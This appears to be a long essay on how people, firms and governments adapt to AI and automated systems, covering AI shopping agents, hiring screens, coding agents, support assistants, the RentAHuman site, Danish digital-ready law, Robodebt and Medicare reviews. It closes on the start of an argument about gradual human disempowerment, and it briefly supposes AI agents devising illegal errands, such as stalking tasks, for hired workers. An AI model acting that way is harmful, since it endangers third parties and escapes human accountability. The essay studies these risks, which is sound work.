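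Much the same rules seem to work for different AI systems. Żatuchin cites a study in which Wu and colleagues worked out which features of web pages AI search engines favour. Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules, and tailoring a page to one of them added only 1% to 8%. Together with the product experiment, this suggests that wording can affect what an AI system picks and that one style will work for most of them. It doesn't show that rewriting a site brings in more visitors or sales. The models in the product experiment were given two descriptions of the same item, whereas a real shopping agent also has to find the page, and may weigh price, reviews and the shop's reputation.

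Even if rewriting works for one seller, it may not help sellers as a whole. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, AI agents make 100 purchases a day between them, and each sale earns £1. If both shops write their own descriptions, each earns £50 a day. One then pays £5 a day for model-written text and wins 89% of the sales, as in the experiment with GPT-4. (The other figures are invented.) It now earns £84 and its rival £11. The rival therefore also pays, the sales return to 50 each, and both shops earn £45. Both earned more before, but a shop that stopped paying on its own would drop to £11. Laurito and colleagues call this kind of cost a "gate tax", which people pay for access to a good model so that other models won't pass them over.

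### How the loop continues

Once people have adapted to a machine reader, its owner may find it less useful and replace it. Something like this seems to have happened with company reports. Cao and colleagues found that after 2011 the negative words on the new list became a poorer guide to share prices. Trading signals often weaken once they are public, so the change in wording may not be the only reason. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of whole sentences, so replacing a negative word with a synonym is less likely to change its result. Over the following year, companies whose investors were better equipped with AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT would class as negative, compared with other companies. Some investor relations departments reportedly run drafts through similar software before publishing them.

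The adapted text can also become training data. Suppose 1,000 equally good people apply for jobs, half of them with AI-polished applications, and the screening software slightly favours polish, so 60 of the 100 people it shortlists have polished applications. The employer then trains new software on those decisions. Because 60% of the shortlisted applications are polished but only 49% of the rejected ones are, the new software may treat polish as a sign of a good candidate, although the people with polished applications are no better at the job. Applicants who notice will polish more. Xu and colleagues warn of this "lock-in" effect, but they did not test it over repeated rounds of hiring. The argument about gradual disempowerment applies similar reasoning to culture as a whole.

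If nearly everyone polishes their application, polish stops helping employers choose. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model in which the employer then gives more weight to experience. This helps experienced applicants, but the employer may reject beginners who would have been good at the job. A fairly cheap extra test between the application and the interview can give those beginners another chance.

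### What is lost, and who gains

A cover letter used to show an employer something about the applicant's effort and writing ability. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* cites evidence that AI help can make these letters less informative. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI help to make applications, product listings and reviews more alike. They also point out that applying now takes so little effort that many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Employers who receive more applications and learn less from each one have another reason to use software to read them.

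Information that doesn't fit the expected form may disappear. An applicant in the study of AI interviewers simplified their answers because "the system couldn't handle nuance". A company that avoids the word "restatement" may still disclose that it had to correct its accounts, but a skimming reader could miss it.

Some of the adaptation is useful. A table that software can parse is often clearer to people too, and takes the writer little effort. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers could also leave managers less room to make the accounts look better than they are, because figures are easier to verify than tone. But the benefits of faster reading go mainly to investors who have the software. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell a company's shares widened more than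 usual after the release of reports that many machines were expected to read. That makes trading more expensive for everyone, including those who read the report themselves.

Writing help can also reveal abilities that poor prose would hide. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* cites a study in which software that corrected applicants' writing, without generating text, increased hiring by making résumés clearer. People who write in a second language probably gain the most. Laurito and colleagues think models may favour model-written prose partly because it lacks signs of the writer's class or nationality. If so, such prose could protect some applicants from prejudice. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers used AI to get past screening software they believed was biased against them. One pasted job advertisements into a word-cloud generator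 to find the most frequent terms and added them to the résumé. These tactics may have helped them get interviews, but they still had to write for software they distrusted.

Other applicants drop out rather than adapt. *Better Together* (2025) cites an experiment that randomly assigned roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the number who continued with their application by about 53%. The best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out before the software could assess them.

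## Are people becoming assistants to AI agents?

Programmers who use AI agents write for a machine all day and have to read what it produces, unlike someone who polishes a résumé for screening software once and then waits. The agent does the main task, while the person explains the task, answers the agent's questions and checks the result. A manager who delegates to capable staff does much the same, but so does an assistant who prepares papers for a busy boss and tidies up afterwards, so a list of duties may not be enough to tell the two jobs apart.

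### How people and agents divide the work

Suppose a hotel's booking site shows some foreign guests the wrong arrival date. A programmer who would once have found and fixed the fault by hand can now give the job to an agent, but still has to:

- write a specification, which describes what the site should show and what counts as fixed
- supply context that isn't in the code, for example that the hotel's accountants rely on the old date format
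- approve risky steps, such as changing the live database
- check the output, by reading the new code or trying a few bookings
- handle exceptions, such as bookings from a partner site that uses a third date format.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the person gives about four instructions. Each instruction leads the agent to take around 10 actions and write 2,400 words on average, so a session can produce almost 10,000 words. Reading that much at 240 words a minute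 would take about 40 minutes.

So far, people seem to be directing agents more than serving them. Each instruction from someone who understood the problem well led to about 12 agent actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as software passing its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowing how to program mattered less. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules the accounts must follow. But the study left out agents that run without a person in the conversation. Those agents do a substantial share of the work, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions there.

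Anthropic's engineers now leave most of their coding to Claude. Claude's share of the code the company adds to its products rose from under 10% in February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026), an article on a Brazilian site for developers. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) gives later figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" its work instead of writing line by line. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and 45 times as much code doesn't necessarily mean 45 times as much useful software.

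### Who sets the pace

Nobody can read 45 times as much code as before. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024 and can carefully read 300 lines an hour. The engineer would now add 4,500 lines a day, which would take 15 hours to read. The engineer therefore has to read selectively, rely on automated tests or get another AI to review the code. Montoro lists code review among the jobs Claude already does at Anthropic. Selective reading can be sensible, just as the head of a large office doesn't read every letter. But the engineer may still have to answer for a fault in code that no person has read.

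Whether engineers end up serving their agents depends largely on who decides how many agents to run. Suppose each change takes 15 minutes to check. An engineer who starts 12 changes a day spends three hours checking them and can start fewer the next day. If the employer expects 40, checking them properly takes 10 hours, so the engineer either works late or approves changes after a glance. The agents can't continue without approval, so the engineer spends the day supplying it and becomes what Doctorow calls a reverse centaur rather than a centaur.

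Another sign is whether the person can overrule the agent. An engineer who is in charge can reject a working solution because it will be hard to maintain, and ask for a different design. If the schedule leaves time only to approve the agent's work, the engineer's approval mainly gives the company someone to blame.

Many workers would like something between the two. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* describes a survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. They favoured automation for 46.1% of their tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. But for 47.5% of tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary. Agents have improved a great deal since the researchers released these data in July 2025, so if workers' wishes have stayed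 the same, the gap has probably grown.

### More work instead of less

Handing the main task to agents doesn't necessarily give people more time. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI intensified work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed the office two days a week and held more than 40 interviews. They published early results in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

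Work grew in three ways. Employees took on tasks that others used to do, and designers and product managers began writing code. They also worked during what had been breaks, sending the AI a prompt over lunch or just before leaving their desk. They kept more tasks going at once, sometimes with several agents running in parallel, and constantly switched attention to check on them. One engineer had expected to save time but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

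Part of the extra work was checking what other people had made with AI. Engineers reviewed and corrected their colleagues' code, coached them, and finished their half-done changes, often through informal requests that were on nobody's schedule. Suppose a designer spends 30 minutes getting AI to write a small feature that the company would otherwise have skipped, and an engineer who hadn't asked for it then spends 40 minutes correcting it. The feature took 70 minutes, but the designer sees only the first 30. It may still be worth having, but the person who decides to make it doesn't do most of the work.

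Ranganathan and Ye think the process reinforces itself because AI speeds up some tasks, people come to expect that speed, and workers rely on AI more to meet the expectation. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university's business school, that extra effort gradually became standard performance. Ye was most surprised that people described momentum and new abilities while prompting, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the effect and called the productivity boost from language models "exhausting".

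The study covered one company in an industry unusually keen on AI and had no similar company without AI for comparison, so the business might have become busier anyway. Correcting AI's work may take less time as the agents improve. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, though some of that code was presumably faulty before any agent touched it. Less time on repairs won't shorten the working day if people fill the time with new tasks, as they did at the company in the study.

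The employees began by accommodating AI, and many enjoyed it. Refusing the faster pace became harder once their managers and colleagues expected it, even though the company had never made a rule about AI. People can therefore slide from accommodation into subordination without anyone deciding that they should.

### Help for beginners, interruptions for experts

Customer support offers better evidence that AI can serve the worker. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less skilled workers solved 30% more. With its help, people with two months' experience did as well as unassisted colleagues with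 more than six.

They also seem to have learned from it. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still solved problems faster than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Customers were politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new workers quit. These results don't look like signs of people serving a machine. However, the most skilled workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little, yet they followed the suggestions increasingly often.

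*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen support staff. The assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions, and staff were again free to ignore it. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so the assistant seems to have made the service more pleasant but no better at solving problems.

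The assistant made things worse for the fifth of staff with the best ratings before the experiment. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back for more help. Staff at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. The researchers think the tool disrupted a routine that already worked well. Customers also wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with brief agreement. The assistant may have spared them the trouble of explaining, or they may have gone along with the first plausible solution.

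The assistant in the first study used GPT-3, and Alibaba developed its assistant in 2023, so a current model might help the best staff too. But both studies suggest that people who are already good at the job benefit most from being free to ignore an assistant.

### Use as a target, and work as training data

An employer could take that freedom away by scoring staff on how much they use AI. In an invented example, an expert clerk solves 90% of problems alone and 87% with the AI assistant, and the company wants staff to use it in at least 80% of chats. A clerk who just meets the target will solve 876 problems per 1,000 chats instead of 900. The company's report will show successful adoption of AI but not the 24 extra customers whose problems went unsolved.

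A target like this might help a beginner who is reluctant to try a useful tool. But AI use is only a proxy for better work, so Goodhart's law applies, as it does to call counts. Staff could meet the target by asking an agent for summaries that nobody reads. If managers then came to see heavy AI use as good work in itself, the purpose of the job would have changed.

Workers can also serve an AI system by teaching it. Alibaba trained its assistant on service chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant they studied may have learned the habits of the most productive workers and passed them on to the rest. An expert's chat therefore both helps a customer and provides an example for the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the company could suffer if experts increasingly copy the assistant, because they would contribute fewer ideas of their own and later versions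 might be worse at solving new problems.

An agent could learn to operate a company's software in the same way, from recordings of keystrokes and clicks. These recordings would capture more than a chat does, including a worker's pauses, mistakes and private messages. It is also unclear what the worker would get in return. At the software firm, beginners got immediate help from the assistant, but the experts got little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms might eventually use the technology to replace support staff altogether, in which case the experts would have helped to train the system that replaced them.

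### Agents that hire people

In all these cases, the AI and the person work for the same employer. On the website RentAHuman, the AI is supposed to do the hiring. Alex Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched the site in February 2026. Becher (2026) explains how it works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

A developer first connects an agent to the site through a software interface, so the agent can send requests without using the web page. Suppose the agent has to check whether a shop exists at a certain address. It searches the profiles for people nearby, compares their hourly rates, and either messages one of them or posts a "bounty", a paid task that people can apply for. The site holds the payment while the worker goes to the address and takes a photo with a time stamp or location. If the agent accepts the photo as proof, the site releases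 the money. The agent uses the worker much as it would use any other online service.

Far more people are offering to work than there are jobs. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. In March, when there were about 590,000, Tani told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than 1 in 100 of those who signed up would have worked. Signing up is free, and many people probably did it out of curiosity. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that early on only 13% of users had connected a digital wallet to receive payment, and that a $40 errand to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants but was still not done two days later.

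Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who looked for work from AI agents and earned nothing. Becher describes what is probably the same attempt, in which Reece Rogers of Wired lowered the asking price to $5 an hour and still heard nothing from the agents.

The most careful count is in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). On 20 February, the researchers downloaded all 303 publicly visible bounties. People had sent 50,953 applications for them, but only 37 bounties were marked "completed", and the site recorded no worker as having filled 35 of those. Requesters can close a bounty by hand, so "completed" doesn't always mean that somebody did the work and got paid. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application and the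 researcher received nothing.

It is also unclear how often an AI was really in charge. People, or programs controlling a browser, posted 204 of the 303 bounties through the ordinary web page. The other 99, about a third, came through the software interfaces meant for agents. A person can use those too, so neither figure measures how many agents acted on their own. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted parts of a programming job, and one called "Clawdia" requested an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out a person behind either. Rogers found that some founders closely managed supposedly independent bots to promote their AI companies. RentAHuman now also appeals directly to human customers on its home page, with the line "You set the budget".

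Workers can't tell from the listing whether a person or an AI agent posted a job. The site labelled 300 of the 303 bounties as coming from a human, including all 99 that came through the software interfaces. A worker who doesn't know who is asking, or why, has trouble judging whether to refuse a dubious job. Mehta and Deshkumar's screening rules flagged 52 bounties, including requests to create fake accounts or impersonate someone, with only one false alarm.

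### Who is the employer?

No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so an agent can't be a party to a contract or pay damages. An Iranian lawyer discusses the consequences in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. If a worker waters a tree for an agent and isn't paid, the worker's contract might be with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or RentAHuman. The site's description of agents that "hire" and "manage" people doesn't make clear which.

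It is just as unclear whether the worker is an employee. Courts disagree about ride-hail drivers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work tightly, but an appeals court in Amsterdam has since reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. Under the UK court's reasoning, the more exactly the software specifies the job, the stronger the worker's claim. An agent that dictates the street corner, the camera angle and the minute of the photo leaves very little to the worker's judgement. But a single errand for $25, the median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's data, bears little resemblance to a job, and the worker can turn it down without penalty.

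Responsibility is hardest to assign when the task is part of a crime. The JURIST article describes a hypothetical stalker who asks an agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The agent pays one stranger to note when a person leaves a building, another to photograph a different address, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and the stalker can see the combined results. The stalker is guilty in that case, but responsibility is harder to assign if the user gave a broad, innocent instruction and the agent came up with an illegal errand by itself, because criminal liability generally depends on what a person intended or knew.

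*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats such arrangements as a chain of delegation, in which a user passes a task to an AI agent and the agent passes part of it to a hired person. Following the chain upwards helps identify the employer, which today should usually be a person or company that connected the agent and funded its account. The worker who takes the photo is then serving that person or company through the agent.

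The chain might one day have nobody at the top. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and then buys back all its own shares, so that it has no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice. Unlike an AI agent, the company could sign contracts and hire people. A worker could sue it over an unpaid bill, but would have no person to persuade if its instructions seemed wrong.

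## Do public services make citizens fit the machine?

People can't choose a different tax office the way a worker can turn down an errand from an AI agent. Anyone who needs a pension or a disability benefit has to deal with the body that pays it, in whatever form it accepts. In return, most democracies give them protections that customers lack, such as a right to hear the reasons for a decision and to appeal against it. Those rights protect people less if the law leaves nothing for an official to reconsider, or if the appeal comes too late. Both are now open questions in Denmark, where ministries write laws with computers in mind.

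### Laws written for computers

In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that, from that July, new legislation should be ready for digital administration. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) gives drafters seven principles. Rules should be clear and have few exceptions. Concepts should mean the same thing in different laws, so that authorities can reuse data they already hold. If "income" means the same in a benefit law as in the tax register, the benefits office can look it up instead of asking for it. Drafters should also prefer objective criteria, which software can apply without human judgement.

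The agency's example of such a criterion is "more than 250 calendar days per year", which software can check, whereas people can argue about what "majority of the year" means. But a majority of the year begins at 183 days, so someone who had lived in a house for 200 days would meet the "majority" test and fail the 250-day one. The example only illustrates wording, and a drafter could have written "more than 182", but it shows how easily a rule can change when someone is only trying to make it computable.

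The guidance leaves some room for judgement. The agency accepts that a person should decide how often a child sees each parent after a divorce. Where most cases follow a pattern, drafters can write objective rules for those cases and let officials decide the rest. Ministries may depart from a principle if they explain why. They must give people who can't use digital services, such as some homeless or disabled people, another way to apply. The agency also suggests letting citizens appeal against an automated decision to a person at a higher authority.

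In *What is digital-ready legislation?*, the agency asks politicians to consider whether an exception is worth the trouble of implementing. The question is fair, because every exception makes software more expensive and riskier. But exceptions often exist for people whose lives don't fit the general rule. These people are usually few, so programming an exception for them looks expensive per person.

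### What Denmark has gained

The parties had seen what happens when nobody thinks about software until a law has passed. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (Gøtze, 2024) mentions a failed system for collecting tax debts, whose cleanup cost an estimated 1.5 billion kroner (200 million euros).

A payment during the pandemic went much better. Parliament gave 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received a public support benefit for April 2020. The authorities could find these people in their registers and paid 2.2 million of them in eight days, according to *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's Danish-language review of the policy. Anyone not found this way could apply. Most recipients didn't have to fill in a form or prove anything, so they don't seem to have been serving the machine.

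Fixed rules can also protect people from officials. Until 2023, each Danish authority decided what evidence people needed to be excused from its online self-service, so the rules could differ between offices. Now people who are exempt from digital post can ask to be excused for that reason alone, as long as the law allows another way to serve them. The change took discretion away from officials and made the digital system easier to refuse. About one Danish adult in five has some difficulty dealing with public bodies digitally.

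Officials have measured the policy's progress mostly by how well ministries comply. Among bills sent to the agency for comment, the share that met the principle on automation rose from 9% to 31% in a year, according to its *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021). Ministries now wholly or partly adopt about 80% of its recommendations. Neither figure measures whether citizens are better off. When the agency surveyed interest organisations and researchers, half thought the policy had helped at least somewhat to make digitisation respect citizens' legal rights. A third thought it had helped little or not at all, and the rest didn't know.

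### When the policy has to suit the software

Programmers in Denmark influence the law, though nobody seems to have planned it that way. *The Double Darkness of Digitalization* (Plesner and Justesen, 2022) draws on 19 interviews with public managers, lawyers, technical experts and others. A legal adviser said that developers who face an expensive rule tend to ask, "Can't we just change the law a bit". The same adviser described a large system that had produced unlawful results. Its designers hadn't wanted that, but each had assumed that someone else was taking care of the law. A mathematician said that legal experts have no chance of understanding the models they are supposed to check. So few interviews can't show how often this happens, but they show how a political choice can be left to people who see it as a technical one.

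Some of this now happens by design. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Denmark's labour market agency normally consults the body that pays benefits while it is still developing a policy, to check whether the IT systems can implement the idea or would better support an alternative. This is sensible, because a benefit that can't be paid out helps no one, but it is also close to what Winner called reverse adaptation. An alternative that reaches the same people by an easier route changes only the means, while one that leaves out people the original idea would have helped changes the policy's purpose to suit the software. Finding out how often that happens would require comparing early proposals with the laws that Parliament eventually passed.

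Gøtze, a Danish legal scholar, accepts that digital administration can be faster and more consistent, but objects to treating discretion as a defect. Officials with discretion can respond to circumstances that Parliament did not foresee and improve their practice as they learn from cases, whereas a mistake in a rigid rule lasts until Parliament changes the law. *From discretion to algorithms*, an earlier study of Danish public organisations, points out that software is meant to take over routine work, so organisations that want more automation have to create more routine work. They do so partly by removing from the law whatever calls for professional judgement.

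Gøtze's example of lost rights is property tax. A Danish agency uses digital models to value the homes and land of about 2.3 million owners. When it issued preliminary valuations in September 2023, a great many were obviously wrong. These valuations could affect owners' tax, but owners had no legal right to complain until they received a final one. Until then, the agency could choose to reopen a case, but an owner couldn't make it do so. It was also unclear whether owners who later won would get full compensation. During this period, owners were subordinate to the system because they bore the cost of its errors and couldn't have them corrected. The older system was hardly better, and the authorities had suspended it in 2013 because of serious faults.

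### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software, without AI, but did far more damage. The government compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from that.

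Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. The tax office has a record of 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages 1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The person claims a benefit only while out of work, and truthfully reports no income. In this example, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200. (The benefit rules are invented.)

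| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | 2,000 | 0 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | 600 |
| Benefit due, if the average were true | none claimed | 200 |

An income of 1,000 dollars would reduce the benefit by half of 800 dollars, or 400 dollars. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights without work, and bills someone who owes nothing 5,200 dollars.

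The tax record and the person's own reports were both correct. The error came from assuming that the money had arrived evenly. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was unlikely to be right for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Many people need benefits because their income is irregular, so the government had chosen a method that failed for the people most likely to receive them.

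To disprove the debt, people had to find old payslips and bank statements. Someone whose former employer had closed might have no way to get the payslips. In effect, the government had accused people of owing money and left them to investigate the claim. Danish law guards against this with the *inquisitorial principle*, which requires the authority to establish the facts of a case. In *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, Motzfeldt (2024) warns that digital administration is putting this principle under pressure in Denmark too.

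Denmark's rule about uniform concepts might have prevented the error, since it tells drafters to use the public registers' definitions of income and of the period it belongs to. But a government could follow that rule in two ways when a benefit is fortnightly and the tax record is annual. It could collect pay data every fortnight, which would adapt the system to people's lives. Or it could base the benefit on annual income, which would end the false debts but might leave someone who had just lost a well-paid job with no help until the next year.

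According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. It recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. People could in theory have disputed the debts, but nearly nine in ten paid at least some of the money. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis to demand it.

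Some people challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging while the scheme was running. But each win cancelled only that person's debt, and the government kept using the method on others. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but carried on for almost three more years. In 2020 it reduced all the debts based on averaging to zero.

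A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It criticised several officials and politicians, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who it said had failed to look properly into income averaging when he was social services minister. It also said that elements of misfeasance in public office, broadly the knowing or reckless misuse of official power, "appear to exist", and recommended some people for referral in a sealed chapter.

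New evidence from the inquiry led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share 475 million dollars, an average of 3,800 each. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over 2.4 billion dollars, more than the 1.763 billion in unlawful debts.

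Robodebt also made ordinary people look like cheats, as did a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Ranchordas (2024) sees both as signs that digital government overlooks the individual, who may make mistakes and struggle to deal with officials. A caseworker who noticed that the income had stopped in the same month as the job might have asked about it before sending a bill.

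### AI and medical claims

Today's AI might have spared people some of this, because it can read old bank statements and work out when the wages stopped. Governments want to use it. The University of Copenhagen's *New bill* (2026) reports that Denmark's digital agency submitted a bill in February 2026 on AI systems that process personal data in public administration. But even when software can read the evidence, someone still has to decide who must provide it and who can overrule the result. Two cases from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, show how much depends on these decisions.

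The first is WISeR, a six-year trial that Medicare started in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other software to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. The treatments include nerve stimulators and some knee operations, which officials consider prone to waste. A doctor or hospital can send in the patient's records for review before the treatment. Otherwise, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

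Under Medicare's rules, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, not the software alone. The doctor's office must supply any missing information and may resubmit the request as often as it likes, but it can't appeal a refusal until someone has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. A patient may therefore need a doctor willing to operate first and risk not being paid. Like the Danish homeowners, patients get their full rights only after the first decision has affected them. The companies also earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests, although Medicare adjusts their pay for the quality of their work.

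The second case is a lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, about a private insurer's Medicare plans. A program called nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. Families allege that UnitedHealth relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it pressured staff to stick to them. The company denies this and says the program is only a guide to what care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether they had.

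The families also allege that patients win over 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of those refused appeal. An elderly person who has just left hospital is in a poor position to start a legal dispute. If the figures are right, 20 of every 10,000 people refused would appeal, and at least 18 would win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that are wrong could be lower than 90%. But if even a tenth of the 9,980 who didn't appeal were wrongly refused, 998 patients would lose care they were entitled to and nobody would correct it.

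In both cases, a person is supposed to be able to overrule the software. How much this protects patients depends on whether reviewers have time to read the file and what happens to those who often disagree with the software.

### Does AI destroy institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that better procedures won't be enough. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as law or journalism, which give courts and newspapers their purpose and legitimacy. Their argument is about how such bodies work internally, so it doesn't depend on the claim that states will need their citizens less as AI does more of the work.

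They argue that AI does this damage even when people use it exactly as its makers intended. People hand over tasks that require skill, so their skills fade, and the remaining experts have to spend their time fixing the AI's mistakes. Automating decisions removes the moments when someone in an organisation would have stopped to think or objected, so the organisation becomes worse at adapting. People also deal with each other less, and lose the trust and sense of common purpose they need in order to disagree productively.

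The customer support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied seem to have learned from their AI assistant, so the evidence on skills doesn't support such a sweeping claim. Public offices could still lose expertise if software decides all the simple cases, because new officials may never get the practice they need for the hard ones.

Robodebt fits the argument about decisions well, but the scheme's central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. Hartzog and Silbey count some automated decision systems as AI, so they might cite it in their favour. I think it counts against blaming the design of AI in particular, since a government did the same kind of harm without AI. The software also left some opportunities to object. Tribunal members and critics did object, and people in government chose to carry on. Other institutions, the courts and a Royal Commission, eventually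 exposed the scheme and secured compensation for its victims, although this took until 2026.

The claim about human connection is harder to judge. The Danish agency expects the opposite effect, because automating simple cases should give specialists more time for complex ones, such as those about a child's welfare. That will happen only if the authorities keep the specialists instead of cutting the budget. Some citizens may also prefer less contact. Someone with a disability, for example, may be glad not to have to persuade an official that they can't use a website.

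Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as transparent, accountable and able to adapt, but many real offices are not like that. Danish authorities recorded people's debts so inconsistently, and sometimes so poorly, that Parliament had to pass a law to help clean up the data. A fair test would compare offices that use AI with real offices that don't. For example, researchers could follow similar benefits offices that introduce AI at different times, and measure how many decisions are wrong and how long people wait to have them corrected. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, offices should get worse after they introduce AI, even where staff have the time and authority to overrule it.

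AI can also make government offices easier to deal with. When the British government tested a chatbot that answered questions from its official guidance in 2023, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful. They could ask in their own words instead of searching hundreds of pages for the right rule. But the government's team judged that the answers weren't yet accurate enough for an official site. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agency that offers such a service still has to decide who pays when the chatbot is wrong. If the agency overpays a claimant who relied on a wrong answer, it could write off the money or demand it back.

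## How could small adaptations add up to a permanent loss of human influence?

An agency whose chatbot gives wrong advice has reasons to treat claimants fairly, because they can vote, sue and talk to journalists. The agency also needs people, because human staff run it and working taxpayers fund it. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued that AI could weaken both pressures throughout society until people could not restore them, a process they called gradual disempowerment. A shorter version of their paper, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference that summer. In October 2026, CBS News introduced the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

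### The argument

The researchers make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems responsive. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
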